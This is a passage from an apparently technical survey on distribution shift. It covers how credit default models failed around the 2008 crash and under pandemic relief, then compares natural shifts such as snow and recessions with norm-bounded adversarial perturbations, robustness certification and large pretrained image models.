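Retraining has to wait for outcomes, as with the subprime models. Under Kiefer and Mayock's 24-month definition of default, the outcomes of all loans made in 2004 were not complete until the end of 2006. A lender that retrained in January 2007 could therefore have used the 2004 loans, which had a default rate of 3.5%, to judge new loans that would default at 11.8%.

The same delay causes the opposite error after a crash. In January 2010 the latest complete vintage was 2007, which had an 11.8% default rate, but only 3.3% of the loans made in 2010 later defaulted. A lender relying on the 2007 vintage alone would have refused many safe borrowers or charged them too much.

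Waiting less time for loan outcomes can distort the data. The LendingClub release contains only loans with a final outcome, and Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in defaults this caused. In an invented group of 100 three-year loans, 15 will eventually default. After two years, 10 have defaulted, 35 have been repaid early and 55 are still running. If the lender leaves out the running loans, the default rate appears to be 10 out of 45, or 22%, instead of 15%, with no change in the borrowers.

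A lender can also track early warning signs, such as a missed payment in the first six months. But it must then guess how many of the late payers will default, and that share can change in a recession.

### Retraining, forecasts and stress scenarios

Retraining works best when conditions change little over the two or three years it takes to observe loan outcomes. It would have worked reasonably well between 2012 and 2016 and badly around the crash. Adding older vintages to the training data makes the model less dependent on the latest vintage, but it also makes the model overestimate defaults in good years and underestimate them in bad ones.

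Economic inputs can reduce that problem, as the pooled purchase-loan model with perfect foresight showed, but the lender has to forecast them. A lender who expected in 2006 that house prices would keep rising would have put that forecast into the model and got a low predicted default rate.

With a stress scenario, a lender can test its loans without predicting the economy. The lender assumes, for example, that unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by a fifth, and then calculates how many borrowers would default. The result can show whether the lender would survive a high default rate, but not which rate to expect. US regulators require large banks to run such tests on their loans.

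A stress test's accuracy depends on how well the model captures borrowers' reactions to those conditions. A tree-based model trained in the boom could make the same prediction for 10% unemployment as for 5.6%, and so predict few extra defaults. Tan's results suggest that even the better design needs some variety in its training data. When it was trained on 2004 loans alone, the gain in the crisis was only 0.004 to 0.009. Older recessions are therefore worth including in the training data for a stress test even if lending has changed since, although the developer has to judge which of the old patterns still hold.

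### What US supervisors expect

Bank supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger of relying on a wrong or misused model. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators issued new guidance on this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces a 2011 text and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

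Under the new guidance, banks should match their checks to the size and importance of each model. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists validation, monitoring and independent challenge among the practices covered. The guidance applies to ordinary default models, including those that use machine learning. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

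The guidance is not binding. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, said the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", as quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Supervisors would not criticize a bank just for departing from it, for example by never testing its default model on a recession. They can still object if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026).

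The guidance also covers only banks. Kiefer and Mayock note that non-bank lenders increased their share of new US mortgages from 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, and that some are highly automated and depend heavily on default models.

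## Credit scores during pandemic relief

Missed payments usually rise with unemployment, and default models learn this pattern from past recessions. In 2020, however, delinquencies fell during a historic rise in US unemployment, as Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021) describe in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* Mortgage delinquency had jumped from 2% to 8% in the financial crisis, but it fell from 3% to 1.8% in the first seven months of the pandemic, according to Fortune's *The lesson lenders learned from the Great Recession* (2021).

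Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that the average household score stayed near 712 from September 2018 until March 2020, then rose 7 points in six months. This happened even though unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, scores took three years to rise by a similar amount.

### Relief payments and payment pauses

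The US government sent people money and increased unemployment benefits, while lockdowns gave them fewer ways to spend. Low-income households were spending as much as before by the end of June 2020, but their card balances still fell, so Kowalik and colleagues suggest that these households used relief money to pay down debt.

The CARES Act, a relief law from March 2020, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year. It also automatically paused payments and interest on student loans held by the Department of Education. The government later extended both programmes.

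Lenders may normally report a paused loan as past due. The CARES Act required them to report it as "current" if the borrower was up to date when the pause began (Goodman, Li and colleagues, *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, 2021). Student loan borrowers who were already behind were also reported as current. Their median score rose from 501 to 575 in a year, according to the New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025).

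Relief therefore changed both people's behaviour and how it was recorded. Some borrowers kept paying because they had more money, while others stopped paying but looked the same in their credit files as those who paid. In September 2020, about 5% of households with one mortgage were making no payments but still counted as current. Among households with the lowest credit scores, the share was about 10%. A model that predicts default uses past payments as an input and later missed payments as the outcome, so the reporting rule distorted both.

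### What raised the scores

Goodman and colleagues argue that payment pauses were the main reason credit scores rose in 2020. Scores rose most among people with low scores, and their recorded delinquencies fell most on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt the law covered.

Kowalik and colleagues give more weight to lower card balances in explaining the rise in credit scores. When the share of its card limit that a household used fell by 10 percentage points, its score typically rose by 9 points. They estimate that lower card use explains about 30% of the rise for the tenth of households with the lowest scores and 40–45% for the rest.

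They agree that the reporting rule protected people who stopped paying. Missing a first quarter of mortgage payments lowered a household's score by 11 to 14 points in 2019 but by only about 1 point in 2020. However, fewer than 2% of all households had a paused mortgage and were not paying it. Without the protection, the average rise between March and June 2020 would have been

4.4 − (13 × 0.02) ≈ 4.1 points.

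This is good evidence that mortgage pauses did little to raise the average score. But the calculation leaves out student loans, which more than 40 million Americans had, so it doesn't show that payment pauses as a whole had little effect. Lower card balances probably explain more of the rise for most people, but the student-loan pause probably explains more of it for those who had been behind on those loans.

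### The defaults that did not come

Models based on normal recessions predicted far too many defaults. Cherry et al. (2021) estimated how many mortgage borrowers should have defaulted, given local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles. The predicted rate peaked at 6.8%, while the actual rate averaged below 2%. That left 1.5 to 2.5 million "missing defaults", and they roughly calculated that payment pauses were large enough to account for them.

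Credit models had treated unemployment as a sign of lost income, but in 2020 many unemployed people still had money coming in. deRitis (2020) reported in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* that by August 2020 credit modellers across the US were refitting their models. Adding an input for income did not fully solve the problem. Breeden (2025) describes in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* trying an index of everyone who received an income, including government support, but neither this nor other indices captured the effect of the payment pauses.

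Forecasters who modelled the relief did better, at least at first. *Loan Delinquency Projections for COVID-19* (Gordon and Jones, April 2020) predicted that delinquency would rise from 2.3% in 2019 to 3.1% in 2021 without relief, but that relief would prevent the increase that year. It still projected a peak of 3.9% in 2025, which does not appear to have come. By a different measure, 5% of household debt was in trouble in the third quarter of 2026, which Derby (2026) described in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* as consistent with pre-pandemic levels.

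### Loans issued in 2021 and 2022

As relief ended, new loans performed worse than their borrowers' credit scores predicted. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* compares credit cards by year of issue. About 8% of cards issued in 2016 became seriously delinquent within four years. Cards issued in 2021 reached that level in just over two years, and those issued in 2022 in less than two.

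Lenders accepted people with somewhat lower scores while scores in general were rising, so new cardholders ranked lower relative to other consumers. The average new cardholder had a higher score than about 50% of consumers between 2014 and 2019, but only 42% by 2021. When the CFPB reweighted the later cards to match the earlier mix of ranks, most of the difference in delinquency disappeared. The CFPB could not tell whether lenders had misjudged the risk or taken it on purpose.

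*Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?*, from the Boston Fed, also found lower scores among people who opened cards in 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2024, new cardholders' average score was higher than before the pandemic.

Credit scores were especially likely to understate risk for people whose scores had recently risen. *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic*, by the credit bureau TransUnion, examined loans from the third quarter of 2021. On cards and personal loans, these borrowers fell behind about as often as people with scores 25 points lower had before the pandemic. On car loans, the difference was 10 points. *The Role of Credit Scores* (Sánchez and Mori, 2023) found that people whose scores climbed above 600 during the pandemic later had unusually high card delinquency compared with people who had improved their scores in earlier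 years.

Credit scores were only part of the reason delinquency rose. In *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025) also point to growing card debt and higher car prices. Monthly payments on new car loans rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023.

Rising scores could also make subprime lending look worse than it was. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15.2% of subprime car-loan balances were late in the third quarter of 2023. When borrowers were sorted by their scores from the end of 2019 instead, the subprime rate was 10.4%. Many of the safer subprime borrowers had since moved into higher bands, leaving a riskier group behind. The rate across all borrowers was 3.5% either way.

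### Student-loan delinquencies return to credit reports

Student-loan payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year the government did not report missed payments to credit bureaus, so lenders saw almost none of them in credit files. The New York Fed estimated that 9.7 million borrowers were behind by the end of September 2024, with 15.6% of all student debt at least 30 days late.

The recorded delinquency rate then rose from below 1% to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025, according to the New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). The table shows how scores changed for borrowers with a newly reported delinquency of at least 90 days.

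| Score before the report | Borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 or above | 0.4 million | −177 |

More than 2.2 million of these people lost over 100 points. The drops were similar in size to those after a new student-loan delinquency between 2016 and 2019, so the scoring formula worked much as it had before the pandemic, but its input data had changed. A lender that approved a borrower with a score of 680 in late 2024 might have seen a score of 540 a few months later, even if the borrower had been missing payments all along.

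The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) reports that about 3.6 million borrowers then defaulted on federal student loans over two quarters. More than three-quarters of them had been up to date or had no payment due in 2019, so pre-pandemic records would not have identified most of them. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was at least 90 days late, but the rate at which loans became seriously late had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72%, according to Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*.

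### What a population stability alarm can detect

A lender that monitored its applicants with the population stability index would have seen the index rise during the pandemic as scores improved. If e is the old share of borrowers in a score band and a is the new share, the index is

the sum, over all bands, of (a − e) × ln(a / e).

Suppose the shares in the low, middle and high bands move from 20/60/20 to 10/55/35.

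| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Middle | 60% | 55% | 0.004 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |

The index is about 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants investigation, and one above 0.25 means a large change.

A band adds to the index whether its share grows or shrinks, because (a − e) and ln(a / e) always have the same sign. If the shares had moved to 35/55/10 instead, with many more borrowers in the low band, the index would also be 0.16.

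A lender that sees from the shares that scores have risen still cannot tell what happened to risk. Suppose the default rates in the three bands were originally 12%, 4% and 1%, for an overall rate of 5%. The new shares are consistent with very different overall default rates.

| What happened | New default rate | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers became safer, and each band kept its old default rate | 3.8% | 0.16 |
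| Scores rose, but nobody's risk changed | 5.0% | 0.16 |
| Scores rose, and then everyone's risk doubled | 10.0% | 0.16 |

In the middle row, borrowers who move up a band keep the default risk they had before. If they are typical of the band they leave, the default rate rises to about 5.5% in the middle band and 2.3% in the high band.

The index can also stay low during an important change, as it did in Forrest and Djurovic's invented data. In Driscoll and colleagues' car-loan data, replacing 2019 scores with recent ones changes the shares of debt in the three score bands from 24, 32 and 44 percent to 17, 28 and 55 percent. The index for that change is only about 0.05, although the subprime delinquency rate differs by almost five percentage points between the two sets of scores. Dividing the scores into more bands would probably raise the index.

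Forrest and Djurovic propose an early-warning measure that gives more weight to the population changes that would most alter a refitted model. This could reduce false alarms. But until borrowers' outcomes are known, this measure too relies on the mix of borrowers, so it could not have detected that relief was hiding missed payments.

### Training on pandemic data

A lender that retrains its model on data from 2020 and 2021 may underestimate how often weak borrowers default. In a hypothetical example, half of a lender's borrowers are strong and half are weak. In normal times, 2% of the strong borrowers and 10% of the weak ones default, but during relief those rates fall to 1% and 2%. A model trained on the relief period will predict an overall default rate of 1.5% when the true rate has returned to 6%.

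If the lender treated the change as a label shift and corrected the total, the model would predict about 4.1% for strong borrowers and 7.9% for weak ones. The model would still underestimate the risk of weak borrowers because relief had helped them more.

According to Breeden, most lenders either left 2020 and 2021 out of their training data or included those years unchanged. Breeden proposes keeping the data but separating the effect of the period from the effect of the borrower. The method first estimates how default risk varies with a loan's age, F(a), and with the calendar date, H(t). It then fits a scoring model in which

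log-odds of default = F(a) + H(t) + (the borrower's risk score).

The first two terms are fixed in advance, so the scoring model is fitted only to what remains. If defaults were unusually rare in one month, H(t) accounts for the difference, so the model doesn't treat that month's borrowers as unusually safe.

Breeden tested this on Fannie Mae mortgages with logistic regression and with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table shows how well models trained on different periods ranked loans in 2022 and 2023, measured by the Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1), where 0 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking.

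| Training period | Trees, unadjusted | Trees, adjusted | Logistic regression, unadjusted | Logistic regression, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 2018–2019 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2020–2021 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Training on unadjusted pandemic data clearly made the tree-based models worse, and adjusting the data reversed most of that decline. But tree-based models trained on earlier years, with no adjustment, did slightly better than those trained on the adjusted data. The pandemic data did less harm to logistic regression, and the adjustment did not help. These results support leaving out the data from 2020 and 2021 at least as much as they support adjusting it.

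The paper's tables contradict Breeden's conclusion that the adjusted pandemic model outperformed models trained on other periods. On 2016–2017 loans, for example, the adjusted trees trained on pandemic data scored 0.61, compared with 0.67 for those trained on 2016–2017 data. Adjustment greatly improved scores in tests on 2020 and 2021 data, but those tests used the actual H(t), which a lender could not have known in advance.

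The experiment is also an imperfect test of whether models learn that weak borrowers repay. Breeden says the loans went to borrowers with credit scores between 660 and 780, which excludes the weakest. In these data, late mortgages rose during the pandemic, probably because Fannie Mae counted paused loans as late. The paper also describes repayment records that end in December 2019, which cannot be right because the models were tested on later years.

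### Macroeconomic adverse selection

Breeden has another explanation for why loans from some years do worse than their borrowers' scores suggest. When interest rates rise, cautious people may put off borrowing, while people who badly need money still apply. Breeden calls this "macroeconomic adverse selection". The mix of borrowers changes because of the applicants' own decisions, not because lenders stopped filtering them, as happened with subprime mortgages. In the earlier example of a lender with two groups of borrowers, the default rate would rise from 3.6% to 4.7% if half of the safer group stayed away, even though nobody had become riskier.

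*Consumer Risk Appetite, the Credit Cycle, and the Housing Bubble* (Breeden and Canals-Cerdá, 2016) tested the idea on fixed-rate US mortgages from 2000 to 2009. After adjusting for loan age and the economy, recorded facts such as credit scores explained only about half of the difference in risk between loans made in different periods. The unexplained risk was higher when loan officers reported weaker demand for mortgages, with a correlation of −0.69 ± 0.30. It was not lower when officers reported tighter standards, although it should have been if lenders' stated policies were driving it.

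This is good evidence that default models were missing something, but weaker evidence of what it was. The study covers a single housing cycle and has no data on people who decided not to borrow. Lenders' reports of their standards may also miss the decline in screening that Rajan and colleagues described. Separating the effects of loan age, date and vintage on risk also requires an assumption, because any two of these determine the third, so a steady trend could be attributed to more than one of them.

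Breeden also finds unexplained risk in mortgages from 2022 to 2024, after interest rates had risen sharply. That fits the theory, but relief had also raised some of those borrowers' scores. The CFPB's results suggest that any effect the theory predicts is smaller in credit cards, since most of the difference between vintages disappeared after the agency accounted for borrowers' score ranks. However, people may be less sensitive to interest rates when they apply for a card than when they take out a mortgage.

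### How well scores still ranked borrowers

Companies that produce credit scores say critics misunderstand what the scores are for. VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* (2023) argues that a score is meant to rank borrowers, while the default rate at each score naturally changes with the economy. People scored in September 2020 defaulted less over the next two years than people with the same scores in 2017 or 2018. TransUnion also says its scores still rank borrowers extremely well. Both companies sell scores, but independent data largely support their claims about ranking.

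The CFPB found that rank explained most of the rise in card delinquency. In Driscoll and colleagues' car-loan figures, the subprime group held 17% of the debt and 74% of the late balances when borrowers were grouped by their scores from a year earlier. When they were grouped by their 2019 scores, it held 24% of the debt and 72% of the late balances. The newer scores therefore identified troubled borrowers more precisely, even though relief had affected those scores.

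Scores that ranked borrowers well overall were still wrong for some groups. If borrowers whose scores had recently risen behaved like people with scores 25 points lower, lenders were ranking some of them above safer applicants. The CFPB's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 43% of people with subprime scores moved up at least one band within a year during the pandemic, compared with 37% before it. Most of these moves would therefore have happened anyway, and a lender that distrusted every recent improvement would have turned away many people who had become safer.

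## Why these shifts are harder to anticipate than small bounded perturbations

In 2019 no lender could have tested its credit model on pandemic relief, because nobody knew how relief would change borrowers' files. A researcher who studies small attacks on an image model can start a computer search for failures the same day, because a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value defines every altered image that matters. Most arguments that natural shifts are harder to prepare for start from this difference. They are largely right, but unlike attacks, natural shifts such as snow aren't chosen to exploit a model's weak points.

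### A set that a computer can search

Besides looking for the worst change within a fixed limit, a program can look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, write this search as

minimize ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

For small bounded perturbations, each image has a safety margin, which is the distance to the nearest altered version that the model gets wrong. If that distance is 6/255 for a photograph of a dog, the model withstands every attack limited to 4/255, but at least one attack limited to 8/255 will succeed. There is no comparable number for how close a driving model is to failing next winter.

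The search usually works by changing the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, a search on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 generally converges within 100 to 1,000 steps if the attacker has full access to the model. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because some defences only hide the gradients that guide the search, and a better attack then succeeds.

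Sometimes a proof can replace the search. Take a model that says "dog" when a weighted sum of pixel values is positive. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the sum can fall by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the sum is 3 and the allowed changes can shift it by at most 2, none of them can flip the answer. For deep networks, a program can calculate such limits layer by layer, but this quickly takes a lot of computation and the limits become loose. In 2019, the best defences without proofs appeared far more robust than anything researchers could certify.

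A certificate of robustness to small perturbations also covers only the images someone has checked. A researcher who certifies 6,000 of 10,000 test images can expect about 60% of future images to be certifiable too, but only if there is no distribution shift between the test set and those future images.

There is no agreed set of changes that next winter or the next recession could bring. A developer can test the model on some of them, such as thicker fog or higher unemployment, but only on those the developer thinks of. One driving model in the Fail2Drive benchmark failed at construction sites when the traffic cones were missing, a change few people would have thought to test.

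### Why a larger bound doesn't help

A developer cannot simply raise ε until the set includes snow, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mentions a simple reason why. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, every value is within 0.5 of the middle grey, 0.5. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every image into the same uniform grey image.

The sets around a cat photograph and a dog photograph then both contain the image g, but a classifier can give g only one label. If that label is "cat", an attacker can make the classifier fail on every image of anything else. With k equally common classes, accuracy under attack cannot exceed 1/k, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet.

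A limit of 0.5 is about 16 times the usual 8/255, but according to the guide, noise limited to 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. Weather can easily change pixels by more than that. White snow on dark asphalt, for example, might raise a pixel value by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Any per-pixel limit large enough to allow this also allows any image to be turned uniform grey.

Other norms have similar trouble. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, limit it to 4 for ImageNet. Brightening all 150,528 values of a colour image by 0.1 gives a change of

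0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39,

almost ten times the limit, although people would recognize the picture as easily as before.

The set also consists mostly of noise patterns that no camera would record, so a model trained on it may become robust to the wrong changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found that training with large limits on the change to each pixel kept improving robustness to attacks of that kind but lowered robustness to a more varied collection of attacks.

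### When the old answer is no longer right

Under concept shift, an automated search for model failures cannot use old labels to check predictions. Suppose a lender in 2005 had obtained every mortgage application it would receive in 2007. It could have run its model on them, but it could not have checked the predictions, because the outcomes depended on house prices that had not yet fallen.

Training a model to keep its old answer can even do harm, for example if a car keeps its dry-road speed in snow.

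### What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Once a shift has begun, a developer usually has plenty of new inputs but few outcomes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the inputs alone are not enough to work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. Even a developer who knew the training distribution p(x, y) and the new input distribution q(x) perfectly would need assumptions strong enough to leave only one possible q(y|x).

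In an invented example, a model has to detect ice on the road from camera images. In training, 20% of the images show ice. The surface looks shiny in 90% of the images with ice and in 10% of those without. The model reports ice whenever the surface is shiny and is right 90% of the time. In a new city, the share of shiny surfaces rises from 26% to 50%. The table gives three explanations for the rise that fit the new images equally well.

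| What happened | Images with ice | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: shiny surfaces are more common but signal ice as reliably as before | 36% | 83% |
| Label shift: ice is more common but looks the same as before | 50% | 90% |
| Concept shift: warm rain has made the roads shiny | 0% | 50% |

Garg and colleagues construct a similar case in which the same inputs fit both covariate shift and label shift. Any method that estimates the error correctly for one must get it wrong for the other. A developer who knows which shift has happened can estimate the error. Under covariate shift, for example, they can weight each labelled training example by q(x)/p(x), provided that every new kind of input also occurred in training. Here p(x) and q(x) are the probability densities of the input in the training data and the new data.

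A model's error under real shifts is often easier to estimate than in the worst case the theorem allows. The same paper proposes estimating it with average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model gets 10% of familiar test images wrong. The method finds the confidence level below which 10% of all the familiar test images fall, say 0.7. If 25% of the new images fall below 0.7, it predicts an error rate of 25%. On a range of shifts, including ImageNet-C and datasets from WILDS, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

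This works if the model becomes less confident when it is more often wrong. In the ice example it may stay confident, since a shiny road looks just as familiar in warm rain. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they failed on groups of images in which a misleading clue was strongly tied to the label. When the researchers instead grouped images by category, without such clues, the problem disappeared, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79.

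In a pure concept shift, the inputs keep the same distribution and only the outcomes change. The accuracy estimate from average thresholded confidence would therefore stay the same, however bad the model had become. The population stability index would not detect the change either. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that adapting to this kind of shift is impossible without labelled data from the new conditions. Regular feedback on past predictions lets developers track gradual drift, but a mortgage lender may wait two years for that feedback.

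### Millions of loans, a handful of recessions

A credit model may train on millions of loans, but all the loans made in 2007 met the same fall in house prices. They are not independent evidence about how borrowers fare in different economies. If default rates vary between years with a standard deviation b, and a lender has m loans from each of K years with an average default rate r, the variance of its estimate of the long-run default rate is about

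b²/K + r(1 − r)/(K × m).

Suppose there are 13 years of data with a million loans each, an average default rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between years, roughly what Kiefer and Mayock's mortgage data suggest. The standard error of the average default rate is about 0.8 points, and almost all of it comes from the variation between years. Ten times as many loans per year would not noticeably reduce it. About 690 independent loans would give the same precision as these 13 million.

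Even counting each year as a separate observation overstates the evidence, because neighbouring years usually belong to the same boom or crash. The US had six recessions between 1980 and 2020, and they affected lenders in very different ways. House prices collapsed in one of them, and missed payments fell in the last. Regional differences add some information, since house prices fell much further in some counties than in others, but national interest rates and lending habits affected all the counties.

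The same arithmetic applies to floods. An operator with a hundred robotaxis caught in one storm gets a hundred recordings of that storm, but learns much less about the next one than it would from a hundred separate storms. A test of small perturbations avoids this problem if its test images are independent, because searching around each of 10,000 images then gives 10,000 independent results.

### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over?

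In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes also protects models against natural ones. If it did, a developer would not need to predict next winter's conditions. The study evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 trained with techniques meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data.

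The artificial changes included norm-bounded attacks and 38 kinds of image corruption, such as computer-generated fog and snow. For natural shifts, the researchers used seven sets of unaltered images. One was ImageNetV2, which another team had built by repeating the original ImageNet collection process with new photographs. Others showed objects in unusual settings or consisted of neighbouring video frames.

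A better model tends to do better on any test set, so a high score under a shift doesn't by itself show robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore drew a curve through the ordinary models, β, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of standard accuracy. They defined

effective robustness = (accuracy under the shift) − β(standard accuracy).

If ordinary models with 76% standard accuracy usually reach 64% on the new images, a model with the same standard accuracy that reaches 67% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

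Techniques that worked well against artificial changes rarely helped with natural ones. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to artificial changes was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks. These low correlations are less surprising than they look, because hardly any of the models had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which left little variation to predict. ImageNetV2 is also a mild shift, with no particular change of weather or place. But the researchers reached similar conclusions with the other natural test sets.

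There were exceptions. Models trained against norm-bounded attacks made more consistent predictions across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training had lowered their overall accuracy, so they were usually still less accurate on those frames than ordinary models. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, adversarial training did raise one model's accuracy by 5.7 points, and the model's effective robustness was 22.7 points.

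Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. The best such model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another, trained on 300 million images, had slightly negative effective robustness.

### Large pretrained models since 2020

The models that Taori and colleagues tested are now old, and most were trained on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet. Later models such as CLIP were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images and scored far better on drawings, paintings and corrupted photographs. This could be because they generalize better to kinds of images missing from their training data, or because their training data included more images like those in the tests.

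Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated the two explanations by removing drawings and paintings from the training data. They labelled thousands of web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from drawings and other renditions, and used the classifiers to select 57 million photographs. They then trained one CLIP model on those photographs and another on 57 million random web images.

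| Training data, 57 million images each | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. Photographs did help, since a model that had seen more of them needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on drawings. The researchers' claim that the apparent generalization of web-trained models is an illusion is therefore slightly overstated. The relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, but nobody has repeated the experiment with the billions of images used to train today's largest models.

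In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web images resembling each group of corruptions in ImageNet-C, including weather, so a high score on that benchmark no longer shows that a model trained on web images can handle something new. They designed six distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated photographs, and tested 58 models on 16 broad classes of object.

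One large model recognized 99.8% of the undistorted images, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images covered with stickers. After training on the same distortions, it recognized 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4% of the stickered images, so much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity. Yet the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of the distortions, whereas a few years earlier people had done far better than models. Unless their training data included similar images, models have improved on unfamiliar images, which is evidence against a simple reading of the "illusion" result.

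Familiar corruptions still cause errors. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model identified 32.6% of ImageNet photographs with artificial snow and 37.0% of those with fog. The paper's method, which adjusts the model during use, raised the score in snow by only one point. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions but more affected by some, including snow, noise and blur. According to *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), such models are also highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which alters an image's resolution.

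Artificial tests remain a poor guide to natural shifts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared several ways of training image models and found that their ranking on natural shifts did not hold on the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C. A model trained from scratch scored 72.2% on ImageNet-C, ahead of three that had learned from another network (70.7% to 71.2%), though the comparison included only one model trained from scratch. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested vision-language models on difficult natural images outside simple classification.

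Large pretrained models have made many shifts less dangerous. Snow, for example, is not new to a model trained on millions of holiday pictures. But developers can't inspect billions of training images, so they can't easily tell which conditions are new to the model. Web data also covers snowy scenes better than the brake readings and steering corrections that go with them.

### Learning what snow does to an image

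If a norm describes snow badly, a developer can try to describe snow itself. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a neural network G that takes a clear image x and a short list of numbers δ, and returns the same scene with snow. Different values of δ produce different snow. The classifier then trains to reduce the average, over examples (x, y) from the training data, of

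the largest value of L(f(G(x, δ)), y) for any δ in Δ.

This is adversarial training with G(x, δ) in place of x + d, where Δ is the range of allowed values of δ. A small change in δ can whiten half the picture, so the set of possible images includes heavy snow without also including uniform grey. Learning G requires a collection of images with snow and one without, but no labels. One of the three training algorithms searches for the worst δ step by step, another tries several random values and keeps the worst, and the third trains on all the random values.

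On parts of ImageNet-C, the method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over other training methods. The experiments also combined two kinds of change, and reused a G learned on one dataset to protect a classifier on another. This reuse matters most for anticipating shifts, because a developer could learn how snow changes images in Michigan and apply that to street scenes from Phoenix.

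The method still needs pictures of the condition in advance. The image generator G can produce only the kinds of snow it was trained on, and any flaws in its images carry over into the classifier's training. The method also keeps the label fixed when the weather changes, which works for road signs but not for driving speeds. Recessions have no obvious counterpart to G. A lender could train one on data from the 2008 recession, but it would have been a poor guide to the 2020 recession.

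Robey's later doctoral thesis includes a method meant to certify models against real-world shifts, tested on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. If a learned generator defines the set of shifts, such a certificate can cover everything the generator produces, but not real snow that the generator fails to reproduce.

### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization defines the set in terms of whole distributions, not single images. The model trains to minimize

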